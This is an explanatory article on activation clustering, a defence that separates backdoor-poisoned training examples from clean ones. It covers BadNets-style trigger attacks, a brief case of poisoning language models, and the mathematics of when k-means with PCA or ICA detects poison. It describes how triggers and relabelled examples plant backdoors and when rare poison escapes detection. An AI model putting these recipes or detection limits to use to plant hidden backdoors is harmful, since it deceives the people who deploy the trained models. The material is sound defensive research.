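# Activation clustering for separating poisoned from clean training examples

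## Backdoor poisoning and what the defender can inspect

Activation clustering finds training examples that an attacker has planted to give a neural network a hidden backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose, such as a sticker, a patch of pixels or a phrase. On all other inputs, the network works normally. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced the method at IBM in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* and released it in the company's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. They tested it on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. The method applies to classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes.

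The people who train a network seldom produce all of its data. They scrape it from the web, pay crowdworkers to label it, or collect it from customers. Anyone involved in these steps can slip in examples of their own, which security researchers call poisoning.

### The stop sign with a sticker

The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues started with 8,612 images of American roads, in which a network had to find the traffic signs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed limits. The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They then trained the network on both the originals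 and the copies.

That is enough to plant a backdoor. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and here the labels say that a plain stop sign is a stop sign while a stop sign with a yellow square is a speed limit. The square is what separates the two groups, so the network learns to rely on it. The three finished networks assigned 90.3% (square), 94.2% (bomb) and 93.7% (flower) of the altered stop signs to the speed-limit class. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

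The source class is the true class of a triggered input, here stop signs, and the target class is the one the attacker wants it assigned to, here speed limits. Chen and colleagues state the attacker's aim as two conditions. If F is the network that clean data would have produced, F* is the poisoned one, T(x) is an input x with the trigger added, and t is the target class, then F*(T(x)) = t for inputs from the source class, and F*(x) = F(x) for any input without the trigger. Real attacks meet both conditions only approximately.

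The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger to examples from other classes and gives them a false label. In a clean-label attack, every altered example has a correct label, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong, and the attacker needs another way to make the network rely on the trigger. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call dirty-label attacks "corrupted-label" and say they are likely to fail if the defender inspects the training set, because wrong labels are easy to spot. Such an inspection is hard to do by hand with tens of thousands of images.

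Backdoor poisoning has since spread beyond road signs to language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents could make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Activation clustering doesn't transfer directly to this setting because it works class by class, and the training text has no class labels.

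### Why test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

People usually check a trained network by measuring its accuracy on a test set, which is made up of examples kept out of training. The test images have no stickers, so they don't trigger the backdoor. The three backdoored sign networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% on clean images, against 90.0% for a network trained without poison. In Gu and colleagues' earlier digit experiments, the backdoor raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it slightly. The attacker wants the network to do well on clean images, since nobody would deploy one that failed on ordinary stop signs.

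Even a careful defender probably could not detect the small loss of accuracy that poisoning causes, because in practice they have only one network and no clean version to compare it with. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes, with five runs per setting. Clean accuracy averaged 77.9% with no poison and 76.8% with 1% of the training set poisoned, a gap about as large as the variation between runs within a setting. The backdoor still worked on 91.7% of triggered images.

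Accuracy broken down by class can reveal more than average accuracy. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, a change largely hidden in the average. But many things besides poisoning lower accuracy on a single class, and the other two triggers reduced accuracy on speed-limit signs less.

The defender's problem is worse if the test set comes from the same poisoned source as the training set. Some test images of a stop sign with a sticker are then labeled "speed limit", so when the backdoor makes the network answer "speed limit", that answer is scored as correct.

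### The threat model

In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can alter some fraction of the training examples, including their labels, but cannot change the training process or the finished network. Such an attacker could be a malicious data curator, a crowdworker, or a compromised data source. The defender has the whole training set, including any poisoned examples, trains the network on it, and can record the network's activations on any example. The defender does not know whether any examples are poisoned, what the trigger looks like, or which class is the target, and has no examples known to be clean.

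In 2018, the method stood out because it needed no verified clean data. Earlier defences against backdoors did, and one required between 10,000 and 60,000 clean examples for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, which has 60,000 training images. A defender with that many clean digits could simply train on them. Researchers still differ on whether to assume clean data is available. *SCR* (2026), a recent detection method, assumes a small set of clean labelled examples, while *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes the defender controls training but has no extra samples. A method that needs no clean data can be used in more places, but it leaves the defender with no direct way to learn what an unpoisoned class looks like.

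The threat model also excludes attackers who train the network themselves. *BadNets* considers this stronger kind of attacker, in cases where the victim either pays an outside firm to train the network or downloads a pretrained one. Guo and colleagues call this full control, as opposed to the partial control of an attacker who only supplies data. The attacker keeps the poisoned examples, so a defender who receives only the network has no training set to cluster.

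It is unclear how often anyone attempts such attacks outside the laboratory. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice. It lists real incidents, including the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, but describes none of them as a backdoor.

### Activations as points in space

What the defender inspects, beyond the examples and their labels, is the last hidden layer. A network of this kind is a stack of layers. Each one takes the numbers coming out of the layer below, multiplies them by its weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ. The results are that layer's activations:

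a_i = φ(W_i a_{i−1} + b_i), where a_0 is the input itself.

The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The output layer turns the activations of the last hidden layer, a_L, into one probability per class. From here on, "activations" refers only to a_L.

The digit network that Gu and colleagues used takes in an image as 784 pixel values, converts it to 512 activations in the last hidden layer, and outputs ten probabilities. Just as two numbers locate a point on a map, the 512 activations locate a point in a 512-dimensional space, where the ordinary formula for distance still works. Running the whole training set through the network produces one point for each example.

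The output layer receives only these numbers, so they must contain everything in the image that affects the classification. But many different points lead to the same class. A genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker both fall in the region that the output layer assigns to "speed limit", but they can fall in different parts of it.

### Two ways to count the poison

A poisoning rate of 1% can refer to the poisoned share of the whole dataset, p, or the poisoned share of the examples labelled as the target class, α. In a dirty-label attack on a single target class, α is much larger than p because all the poisoned examples have the target label.

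Let q be the target class's share of the dataset before the attack. The attacker takes examples amounting to a fraction p of the dataset from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them. The target class grows from q to q + p, and p of that is poison, so

α = p / (q + p).

With ten balanced classes q is 10%, and p = 1% gives α = 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9%. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10:

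| Share of dataset poisoned (p) | Poisoned images | Target class after poisoning | Poisoned fraction of the class (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 5,050 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 500 | 5,500 | 9.1% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 7,500 | 33.3% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50.0% |

Tamang checked the formula against actual counts. At p = 10%, the CIFAR-10 target class held exactly 10,000 images, half of them poisoned. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, the same p added 471 poisoned images to a class of 1,214, giving an α of 28.0%, compared with the predicted 27.9%. The same poisoned share of a dataset can therefore make up half of the target class or just over a quarter of it. With a hundred balanced classes, p = 1% would be enough to bring α to 50%. Activation clustering examines one class at a time, so α is the relevant measure.

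The calculation changes slightly with the details of the attack. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) notes that poison can replace existing examples or be added to them. If it is added, the formula stays exact as long as p is measured against the original size of the dataset. In a clean-label attack that alters images already in the target class, the class does not grow, so α is p / q. The formula also assumes a single target class. In the main digit experiment of Chen and colleagues, every class was a target (0s were relabelled as 1s, 1s as 2s, and so on, with 9s relabelled as 0s), so poisoning 10% of each class meant poisoning 10% of the dataset.

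Published figures need some care because "poisoning rate" may refer to the poisoned share of the dataset or of the class. Guo and colleagues write α for the share of the dataset and β for the share of the class, whereas *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) uses α for the share of the class.

### Measuring detectors and attacks

Researchers who test a detector plant the poison themselves, so they know which examples it should flag. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Neither rate is informative alone, since a detector that flags everything scores 100% on both.

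When poison is rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged examples are clean. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. With the 500 poisoned images among 50,000, it flags 450 poisoned images and 495 clean ones, so its precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, is under one half. Chen and colleagues report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate, alongside accuracy. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because if α is 10%, a detector that flags nothing correctly classifies 90% of the class.

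Some detectors give each example a suspicion score without setting a cutoff for flagging it. Lowering the cutoff catches more poisoned examples but also flags more clean ones. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all cutoffs. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Tamang points out that the AUC and the true positive rate are undefined on a dataset with no poisoned examples. The false positive rate is still defined there and measures how often the detector flags clean examples.

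The attack success rate measures how well the attack works, not how well the detector does. Researchers add the trigger to test inputs from every class except the target and count the share that the network assigns to the target class. They exclude the target class because its members would count as successes anyway. An unpoisoned network also assigns some of these inputs to the target class by mistake, and Tamang measured a rate of 3.9% on CIFAR-10. A high rate before any defence confirms that the backdoor works. If the rate after a repair is close to an unpoisoned network's and clean accuracy is intact, that is good evidence that the backdoor is gone. The defender in this threat model can't compute the rate, however, because doing so requires a copy of the trigger.

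## The assumption that poisoned examples sit apart from clean ones

Activation clustering works only if the poisoned examples in a class lie in a different part of the activation space from the clean ones, and far enough away for a clustering algorithm to find the gap. Nothing in the definition of a backdoor guarantees this. The case for expecting it rests on three premises:

1. The network assigns poisoned and clean examples to the target class for different reasons.
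2. Different reasons leave different activations in the last hidden layer.
3. That difference is larger than the natural variation among the clean examples of the class.

Chen and colleagues argue that a network gives poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons. They more or less assume that this difference shows up in the activations, then test both claims together by checking whether the clusters match the split between poisoned and clean examples.

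### Different reasons for the same label

According to "Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering", a clean speed-limit sign activates the features the network has learned for speed limits. A stop sign with a sticker activates the features of both stop signs and the sticker, which together lead the network to answer "speed limit".

The trigger alone may even be enough to make a network predict the target class. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) pasted a box-shaped trigger onto 200 images from a single class of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and gave them the target label. These images made up 0.5% of the training set. The trained network assigned 99.6% of triggered images from that source class to the target class, and 98.7% of random images that had the trigger but belonged to no class. The random images contained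 no source-class features, so the trigger must have caused those predictions. The network assigned only 54.6% of triggered signs from all classes to the target class, which suggests that the features of the original sign compete with the trigger.

The attacker's labelling scheme also affects how the network uses the trigger. In the digit experiment of Chen and colleagues, each poisoned digit was relabelled as the next one, so the network has to recognise both the digit and the trigger. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of scheme with one that has a single target class, using maps of the image regions that predictions on CIFAR-10 depend on. The region was concentrated around the trigger when there was a single target class, but shifted to the rest of the image when each class took the label of the next. Under both schemes, the network arrives at a poisoned image's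 label in a different way than it does for any clean image of the target class, though attackers can narrow the difference with triggers that work only on chosen source classes.

### What training does to activations with the same label

It doesn't follow that the last hidden layer preserves the difference. The output layer computes a score for each class c from the activations a,

z_c = w_c · a + b_c,

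and the network picks the class with the highest score. Both groups need only satisfy z_t > z_c for every class c other than the target t. They can do that even from the same point. An earlier layer could in principle work out "speed-limit features, or a sticker" and pass on only the result, and the reasons would then be invisible by the time they reached the last hidden layer.

Training can push the activations of poisoned and clean examples with the same label closer together. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and continued training after the networks classified practically every training example correctly. The activations of examples with the same label moved towards their class mean, which is part of what they named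 neural collapse. A complete collapse would put poisoned and clean examples with the same label on a single point, so no clustering algorithm could separate them.

The relevant labels are those in the training data, including the false ones. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) concludes that dirty-label poison should end up nearly identical to the clean target examples in activation space. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, triggered images from all nine other classes moved into a compact region near the target class. But a gap could still separate them from the clean examples, and Granziol leaves open how much this remaining deviation matters.

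Real networks stop short of complete collapse, and poison may be one reason. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) measured the spread of activations within classes relative to the spread between them, which is zero at full collapse. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, it was 0.16 without poison, and 1.35, 2.25 and 5.06 with 5%, 10% and 20% of the training set poisoned. They found no significant difference on CIFAR-10, and the values barely changed on CIFAR-100 (0.89 without poison, 0.92 at 1% and 0.88 at 5%). Because the measure averages over all classes, it can't show whether the extra spread on GTSRB is a gap between poisoned and clean examples in the target class, although that is the natural guess.

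Poisoned examples may stay apart from clean examples of their target class because they resemble their source class. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that networks tend to give similar inputs similar activations. They corrupted between 2.5% and 40% of training labels at random and found that the more a network memorised the wrong labels, the more loosely the activations of test images clustered, at least until memorisation became heavy. A stop sign with a sticker still looks mostly like a stop sign, so its appearance should pull its activations towards those of other stop signs, while its label pulls them towards those of speed limit signs. The comparison is imperfect because random label errors have no trigger that the network could learn as a shortcut.

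In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) provide more direct evidence. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as cats with ships, and trained a network on the five labels. The activations collapsed by the usual measures, but the two original classes still formed separate clusters inside each merged class, even after 1,000 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues compressed the activations to two dimensions and split each merged class with two-cluster k-means, which activation clustering also uses. A classifier trained on the recovered labels reached 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about as good as a network trained on the true labels.

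Examples that share a label can stay apart, as activation clustering requires. Whether they do may depend on the architecture. Yang and colleagues saw these clusters in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks. However, Chen and colleagues got a perfect separation on traffic signs with a variant of VGG, so using VGG does not by itself rule the method out.

### The original experiments

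In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each MNIST class, using a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They trained a small convolutional network on this data, reduced its activations to ten dimensions and split each class in two with k-means. The clusters separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy and an F1 score of 99.96 (out of 100). Accuracy was lowest for the zeros, at 99.89%. Results with 15% and 33% poison were nearly identical.

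Running the same procedure on the raw pixels lowered accuracy to 58.6% and the F1 score to 15.8. This accuracy is far below the 90% from flagging nothing, so k-means did find two groups in the pixels, but they were presumably groups of handwriting, such as slanted and upright digits. The trigger occupies only a small corner of the image, and training makes it prominent in the activations.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, explain this by arguing that the trigger alone strongly indicates the label, so training a network to classify favors amplifying the trigger from layer to layer. In a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, they too found no usable separation in the pixels but a clear one in the learned features from a layer near the end of the network.

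At 33% poison the raw pixels did much better, with 90.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.4, although the trigger was no larger. The reason lies in how k-means chooses a split, and it also gives the third premise a precise meaning. The algorithm looks for the two groups that account for as much of the squared distance from the class mean as possible. If a fraction α of the class is poisoned, and the means of the poisoned and clean examples are a distance Δ apart, splitting them accounts for α(1 − α)Δ² per example. A natural split into two equal halves whose means are δ apart accounts for δ²/4. The poison wins only if

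α(1 − α)Δ² > δ²/4.

This requires Δ to be 1.06 times δ at α = 33%, 1.67 times at 10%, and about five times at 1%. The calculation leaves out the reduction to ten dimensions, which changes the distances, but rarer poison clearly has to lie further away.

Tran and colleagues prove something similar for their own detection method, which scores examples along the direction in which a class varies most. The method is guaranteed to work if the squared distance between the poisoned and clean means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The guarantee therefore requires a distance of at least 7.7σ at 10% poison and 24.5σ at 1%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work when the means are closer.

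Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other datasets. LISA consists of video frames from a car driving on American roads. They cut out the signs, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, sorted them into five classes, and added stop signs with a Post-it-like patch to the speed-limit class. With 15% and with 33% poison, the clusters exactly matched the true split between poisoned and clean examples. The other dataset was film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, which a network had to classify as positive or negative. They added the signature "-travelerthehorse" as a trigger to the end of positive reviews and relabelled those reviews as negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, the clustering's accuracy and F1 were again 100%.

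These are easy cases. The images are tiny, there are at most ten classes, and a signature that no genuine reviewer would use is about as consistent a cue as a network could get. Perfect scores here are weak evidence about how the method would do on larger photographs with hundreds of classes, or against triggers that blend into the image. Chen and colleagues also didn't report results below 10% poison, where the inequality above is harder to satisfy. On LISA they couldn't have, because the network didn't learn the backdoor at 10% poison or less.

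A trigger that people would overlook can still stand out in a network's features. Tran and colleagues changed a single pixel in photographs of planes and labelled them as birds. Adding these images to the clean birds raised the largest singular value of the class's features, a measure of their spread along their main direction, from 1,194 to 1,613. With cars labelled as cats, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

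Hou and colleagues raise another doubt, about which layer to use. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues detected poison better using only the last hidden layer than when they included earlier layers. On CIFAR-10, with poisoned examples from each class relabelled as the next class, Hou and colleagues saw the poison separate in shallow and middle layers but less clearly in deeper ones. Their evidence is two-dimensional plots of all classes together, so poison that blends in there might still stand out within its own class. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that the last hidden layer also works best beyond MNIST.

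### Natural variation within a class

A class of handwritten 4s is fairly uniform, but if a class contains several kinds of thing, k-means might separate those kinds and leave poisoned examples in both clusters. Poison from several source classes could cause a similar problem by splitting into several groups. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, "7+", and used it as both a target and a source. On LISA they targeted the warning signs, a class that includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, road dips and traffic lights.

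| Source of the poison | Target class | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7+ | 99.93 | 99.78 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 7+ | 99.90 | 99.68 |
| 7+ | 0 | 99.98 | 99.95 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 0 | 99.97 | 99.90 |
| Stop signs and speed limits | Warning signs | 100 | 100 |

The second row is the hardest digit test because both the class and the poison are mixed. Splitting off one digit from the other two would account for roughly (1/3)(2/3) = 0.22 times the squared distance between them. For poison at 15%, the level Chen and colleagues report for this class, the factor is only 0.13. The poison therefore had to lie at least 1.3 times as far from the clean digits as one digit lay from the other two, and evidently it did. The warning-sign test was easier because 30% of the class was poisoned, a level Chen and colleagues chose so that the network would learn both backdoors.

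They explain the result with a plot of the 7+ class alongside clean 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned digits lie together, close to the clean digits of their source classes, while the 7s, 8s and 9s are much less separated from one another. When 7s and 8s have separate labels, confusing them is an error that training reduces. When both are labelled 7+, confusing them is no longer an error, so the training signal doesn't separate them. The network still has to distinguish a clean 4 from a 7+, however, so it keeps its features for 4s, and a 4 with a trigger also activates those features.

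This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nothing pushed the cats and ships of Yang and colleagues apart either, yet they formed separate clusters. The similarity of a class's members seems to matter as much. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from the buses, pickup trucks and trains in the same group. With random groups, the subclasses separated much more clearly. The mixed classes of Chen and colleagues may have been a mild test, because a handwritten 7 can look a lot like a 9 and most American warning signs are yellow diamonds. A class that combines things as different as cats and ships could well split along that line instead.

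It is also uncertain how generally poison stays close to its source class. Tang and colleagues found that poison from two source classes overlapped, away from the clean target images, as expected if the trigger dominates. In Granziol's much deeper network, triggered images ended up near the target class. The method needs only a gap between poisoned and clean examples, but the size of that gap depends on where the poison lies. Poison that stays near its source is about as far from the clean target examples as one class is from another, a distance that training actively maintains. If poison has moved most of the way to the target, the remaining gap may be no larger than the differences between individual clean examples.

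## From a trained network to two clusters per class

How wide that gap has to be depends on how the defender turns activations into clusters. Chen and colleagues do it in five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the finished network and record its activations.
3. Sort the activations into one group per class.
4. Reduce each group to about ten dimensions.
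5. Split each group into two clusters with k-means.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not a class contains poison, so a separate test has to decide whether either of them is poisoned.

The defender trains a network on the suspect data because poisoned examples stand out only in the activations of a network that has learned the backdoor. Nobody has to deploy this network. Everything after the training takes little compute. For MNIST and a network with 512 activations, like the one in *BadNets*, step 2 produces about 31 million numbers, which step 3 sorts into ten groups of roughly 6,000 points. If the last hidden layer outputs a grid of numbers instead of a list, Chen and colleagues flatten it into a list first.

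### Grouping by label or by prediction

Chen and colleagues describe step 3 inconsistently. Their text groups the activations by label, but their pseudocode groups them by the class the network predicts. The two versions give the same groups if the network predicts the given label for every training example, which is nearly true of a network trained for long enough on an easy dataset. They differ when the prediction doesn't match the label, for example when a stop sign with a sticker is labeled "speed limit" but the network still classifies it as a stop sign.

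Suppose a speed-limit class has 5,500 examples, 500 of them poisoned, and the network has learned the false label for only 450 of those. Grouping by label keeps all 500 in the speed-limit group. The 50 with unlearned labels should be the easiest to catch there, because their activations lie on the stop-sign side of the output layer's boundary. Grouping by prediction moves those 50 in with the genuine stop signs, which they closely resemble, so they would probably escape detection.

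Grouping by label is therefore the safer choice, especially if training stopped early or the network learned the backdoor only partly. However, accidentally mislabelled examples also stay in the wrong class, where they lie far from the other examples and can distort the clusters. IBM's own toolbox groups by label.

### Why reduce the dimensions

K-means relies on the distances between examples, which become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Google's developer guide *Advantages of k-means* explains that the standard deviation of these distances shrinks relative to their mean.

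If a bell-shaped cloud of points has the same spread σ in every direction, the distance between two random points in 512 dimensions averages about 32σ, with a standard deviation of 3% of that average. In ten dimensions, the standard deviation is about 23% of the average. If a second such cloud lies 5σ away from the first, two points from different clouds in 512 dimensions are typically 1.2% further apart than two points from the same cloud, which is easy to miss. In ten dimensions they are 50% further apart, provided the reduction has preserved the gap.

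This argument slightly overstates the problem, because k-means compares points with the averages of groups, and averaging cancels most of the noise. Directions of pure noise also add the same scatter to every candidate split, so with enough data they don't change which split is best, though they do make it harder to find. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library that supplies many of these routines, recommends trying more starting points when the data are sparse and high-dimensional.

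Chen and colleagues settled on ten dimensions, but six and fourteen gave roughly equal results.

### PCA, ICA and whitening

The standard way to reduce dimensions is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on. Keeping the first ten directions gives each example ten coordinates. PCA doesn't rescale these coordinates, so a class that varies five times as much along one direction as along another still does afterwards.

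Chen and colleagues preferred independent component analysis (ICA), which they found more effective, though they give no figures for the comparison. Hyvärinen and Oja's *ICA tutorial* defines ICA as a search for linear combinations of the original variables that are as statistically independent as possible. This is a stronger condition than PCA satisfies, since PCA's coordinates are uncorrelated but can still carry information about one another.

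Independence is probably not what makes ICA better here, however. The usual algorithm, FastICA, has two stages. It first whitens the data, which means rescaling every retained direction to the same variance. If u_k is the kth principal direction, λ_k the variance along it, and ā the mean activation of the class, the whitened coordinates of an example with activations a are

z_k = u_k · (a − ā) / √λ_k.

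FastICA then rotates the whitened points until their coordinates look as little like bell curves as possible, which is how it finds independent components. But a rotation R leaves every distance unchanged:

‖Rz − Rz′‖ = ‖z − z′‖.

Vicente, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2006), in *Equivalence of some common linear feature extraction techniques for appearance-based object recognition*, conclude that a classifier based only on distances does exactly as well on whitened PCA as on ICA. They tested this on ten face photographs of each of 40 people, giving each photograph the label of its nearest neighbour. FastICA and whitened PCA performed equally with 5 to 200 components. The equivalence can fail if a method then uses only some of the components, or with other ICA algorithms, such as Infomax, whose output need not be a rotation of the whitened data.

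K-means uses all ten coordinates and depends only on distances, so the conclusion applies to activation clustering too. The whitening step in scikit-learn's *FastICA* projects the data onto the same principal components that PCA would keep. The only difference that affects k-means is therefore the rescaling, which scikit-learn's *PCA* can also do but doesn't by default. A defender could turn it on and skip the rotation, which is the computationally intensive part of ICA.

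Whitening discards information about which directions vary most, so it may not help. Whether it does depends on how k-means chooses a split.

### What k-means minimises

K-means looks for two centres, μ₁ and μ₂, that make the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre as small as possible:

J = Σ_i min(‖x_i − μ₁‖², ‖x_i − μ₂‖²).

The algorithm starts from two provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps. Neither step can increase J, so the process eventually stops, but it may stop at a split that is better than similar splits but not the best overall. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm several times from different starting centres and keep the split with the lowest J.

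The choice of starting centres matters more when poisoned examples are rare. If 1% of the class is poisoned and two randomly chosen examples serve as the starting centres, both are clean 98% of the time. One of the centres can still move to the poisoned examples, but it is not guaranteed to.

Chen and colleagues also tried DBSCAN, which joins points in dense regions; Gaussian mixtures, which fit a bell-shaped cloud to each cluster; and affinity propagation, which picks representative examples and assigns the others to them. They found k-means the most effective in speed and accuracy, again without giving figures. It is a little surprising that k-means beat Gaussian mixtures, because poisoned examples need not be scattered in the same way as clean ones. A general mixture lets each cloud have its own size and shape, while k-means, according to scikit-learn, amounts to fitting clouds that all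 have the same variance. Perhaps the clusters in their data were so far apart that the extra flexibility made no difference.

### How far away the poison must lie

The inequality in the previous section compared separating the poison with splitting the class into two equal natural subgroups. K-means can also split a class that has no subgroups, by cutting a single smooth cloud down the middle. A simplified calculation shows when separating the poison gives a better clustering than that cut.

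The calculation assumes that the clean and poisoned examples in a class each form a Gaussian cloud, and that a fraction α of the class is poisoned. Both clouds are widest in the same direction, with standard deviation σ along it, and their means are Δ apart at right angles to that direction. The calculation compares only two candidate splits.

The first separates the poison exactly and removes the same α(1 − α)Δ² per example as in the earlier inequality. That figure comes from the distance between each group's mean and the class mean, which is αΔ for the clean examples and (1 − α)Δ for the poisoned ones:

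(1 − α)(αΔ)² + α((1 − α)Δ)² = α(1 − α)Δ².

The alternative is to halve the class along its widest direction, regardless of which examples are poisoned. If the activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in that direction, the means of the two halves lie σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, on either side of the center. This split therefore reduces the average squared distance to the cluster mean by (2/π)σ², or about 0.64σ².

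Separating the poison wins if α(1 − α)Δ² is greater than (2/π)σ², or

Δ/σ > √(2 / (πα(1 − α))).

The gap has to be about 1.6 times the spread at α = 50%, 2.7 times at 10%, 8 times at 1%, and 25 times at 0.1%. Rarer poison needs a larger gap because moving a centre to it brings the centre closer to only a few examples, while halving the class brings most of the examples a bit closer to a centre. When α is small, poison that is ten times rarer must lie about three times further away. The distance in the guarantee Tran and colleagues proved for their own method grows at the same rate.

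### The same calculation after whitening

Whitening shrinks the widest direction, which makes halving the class less attractive. But it can also shrink the direction in which the poison lies.

Let s be the standard deviation of each cloud along the line between the two means. The variance of the whole class along that line is s² + α(1 − α)Δ², where the first term comes from the scatter within the clouds and the second from the gap between them. Whitening rescales this total to 1, so separating the poison now removes

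α(1 − α)Δ² / (s² + α(1 − α)Δ²)

per example. Every other retained direction also has variance 1, and halving the class along any of them removes 2/π. The poison wins if the fraction is greater than 2/π, which rearranges to

Δ/s > √(2 / ((π − 2)α(1 − α))) ≈ √(1.75 / (α(1 − α))).

| Poisoned fraction of the class (α) | Without whitening, Δ/σ must exceed | With whitening, Δ/s must exceed |
|---|---|---|
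| 50% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 33% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 8.0 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 42 |

The numbers in the last column are higher, but they are multiples of s rather than σ. Whitening lowers the required distance if σ is more than about 1.66s, whatever the value of α. Suppose 10% of a class is poisoned and the class is three times as wide along its widest direction as along the line to the poison. The poison must then lie 8s away without whitening, but only 4.4s away with it. If the class is equally wide in both directions, whitening raises the required distance from 2.7s to 4.4s.

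This may be why Chen and colleagues found ICA better than PCA. It would only require their classes to have been moderately elongated. It also fits with k-means handling elongated clusters poorly, according to scikit-learn. This explanation is a guess, because they don't report how widely the activations spread in different directions.

### Where the calculation falls short

Clusters can still be impure even when the split scores better than the cut through the middle. K-means places the boundary halfway between the two centres, even if one group is nine times as large as the other. With α = 10%, equal spread in all directions and no whitening, the minimum distance between the two means is 2.7σ. At that distance, a boundary halfway between them puts about 9% of the clean examples on the wrong side. These are 8% of the class, so the "poison" cluster would be nearly half clean. The stray examples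 then pull its centre towards the clean cloud, which moves the boundary further in. At the whitened threshold of 4.4s, a halfway boundary misplaces only about 1.4% of the clean examples.

The near-perfect results on MNIST imply a much larger gap. If the clouds were bell-shaped, the 99.97% accuracy that Chen and colleagues report at 10% poison would correspond to a Δ of about 7s. With whitening, a gap of that size would let k-means separate the poison down to an α of about 4%, below which it should start to split the class in half instead. This is a rough extrapolation, because the gap may change when the network trains on fewer poisoned examples. Finding the true limit requires experiments with rarer poison.

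Real activations need not form bell-shaped clouds either. Halving a bell curve removes 64% of its variance, but halving a flat distribution removes 75%, and halving a class that consists of two tight, equal lumps removes nearly all of it. Such a class is a particular problem after whitening. If the lumps are δ apart and each has a spread of w, the poison wins only if

√(α(1 − α)) · Δ/s > δ/(2w).

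Without whitening, the split depends on how far apart the groups lie. Whitening makes it depend on that distance relative to the groups' own scatter, so the clustering can separate two compact subgroups from each other instead of separating poisoned from clean examples, even if the subgroups are close together. Outliers can also pull a cluster's centre towards them or, as Google warns, end up with a cluster of their own.

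The reduction to ten dimensions can also remove the separation between poisoned and clean examples before k-means runs. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and the gap contributes α(1 − α)Δ² to the variance along its direction. With Δ = 10s, poison at α = 10% raises that variance from s² to 10s², but at 1% only to about 2s². If ten other directions vary more than that, PCA drops the one that separates the poison. FastICA normally starts from the same principal components, so whitening can't restore that direction. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the gap probably lay within the first six components, since six worked about as well as fourteen.

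### Differences between software versions

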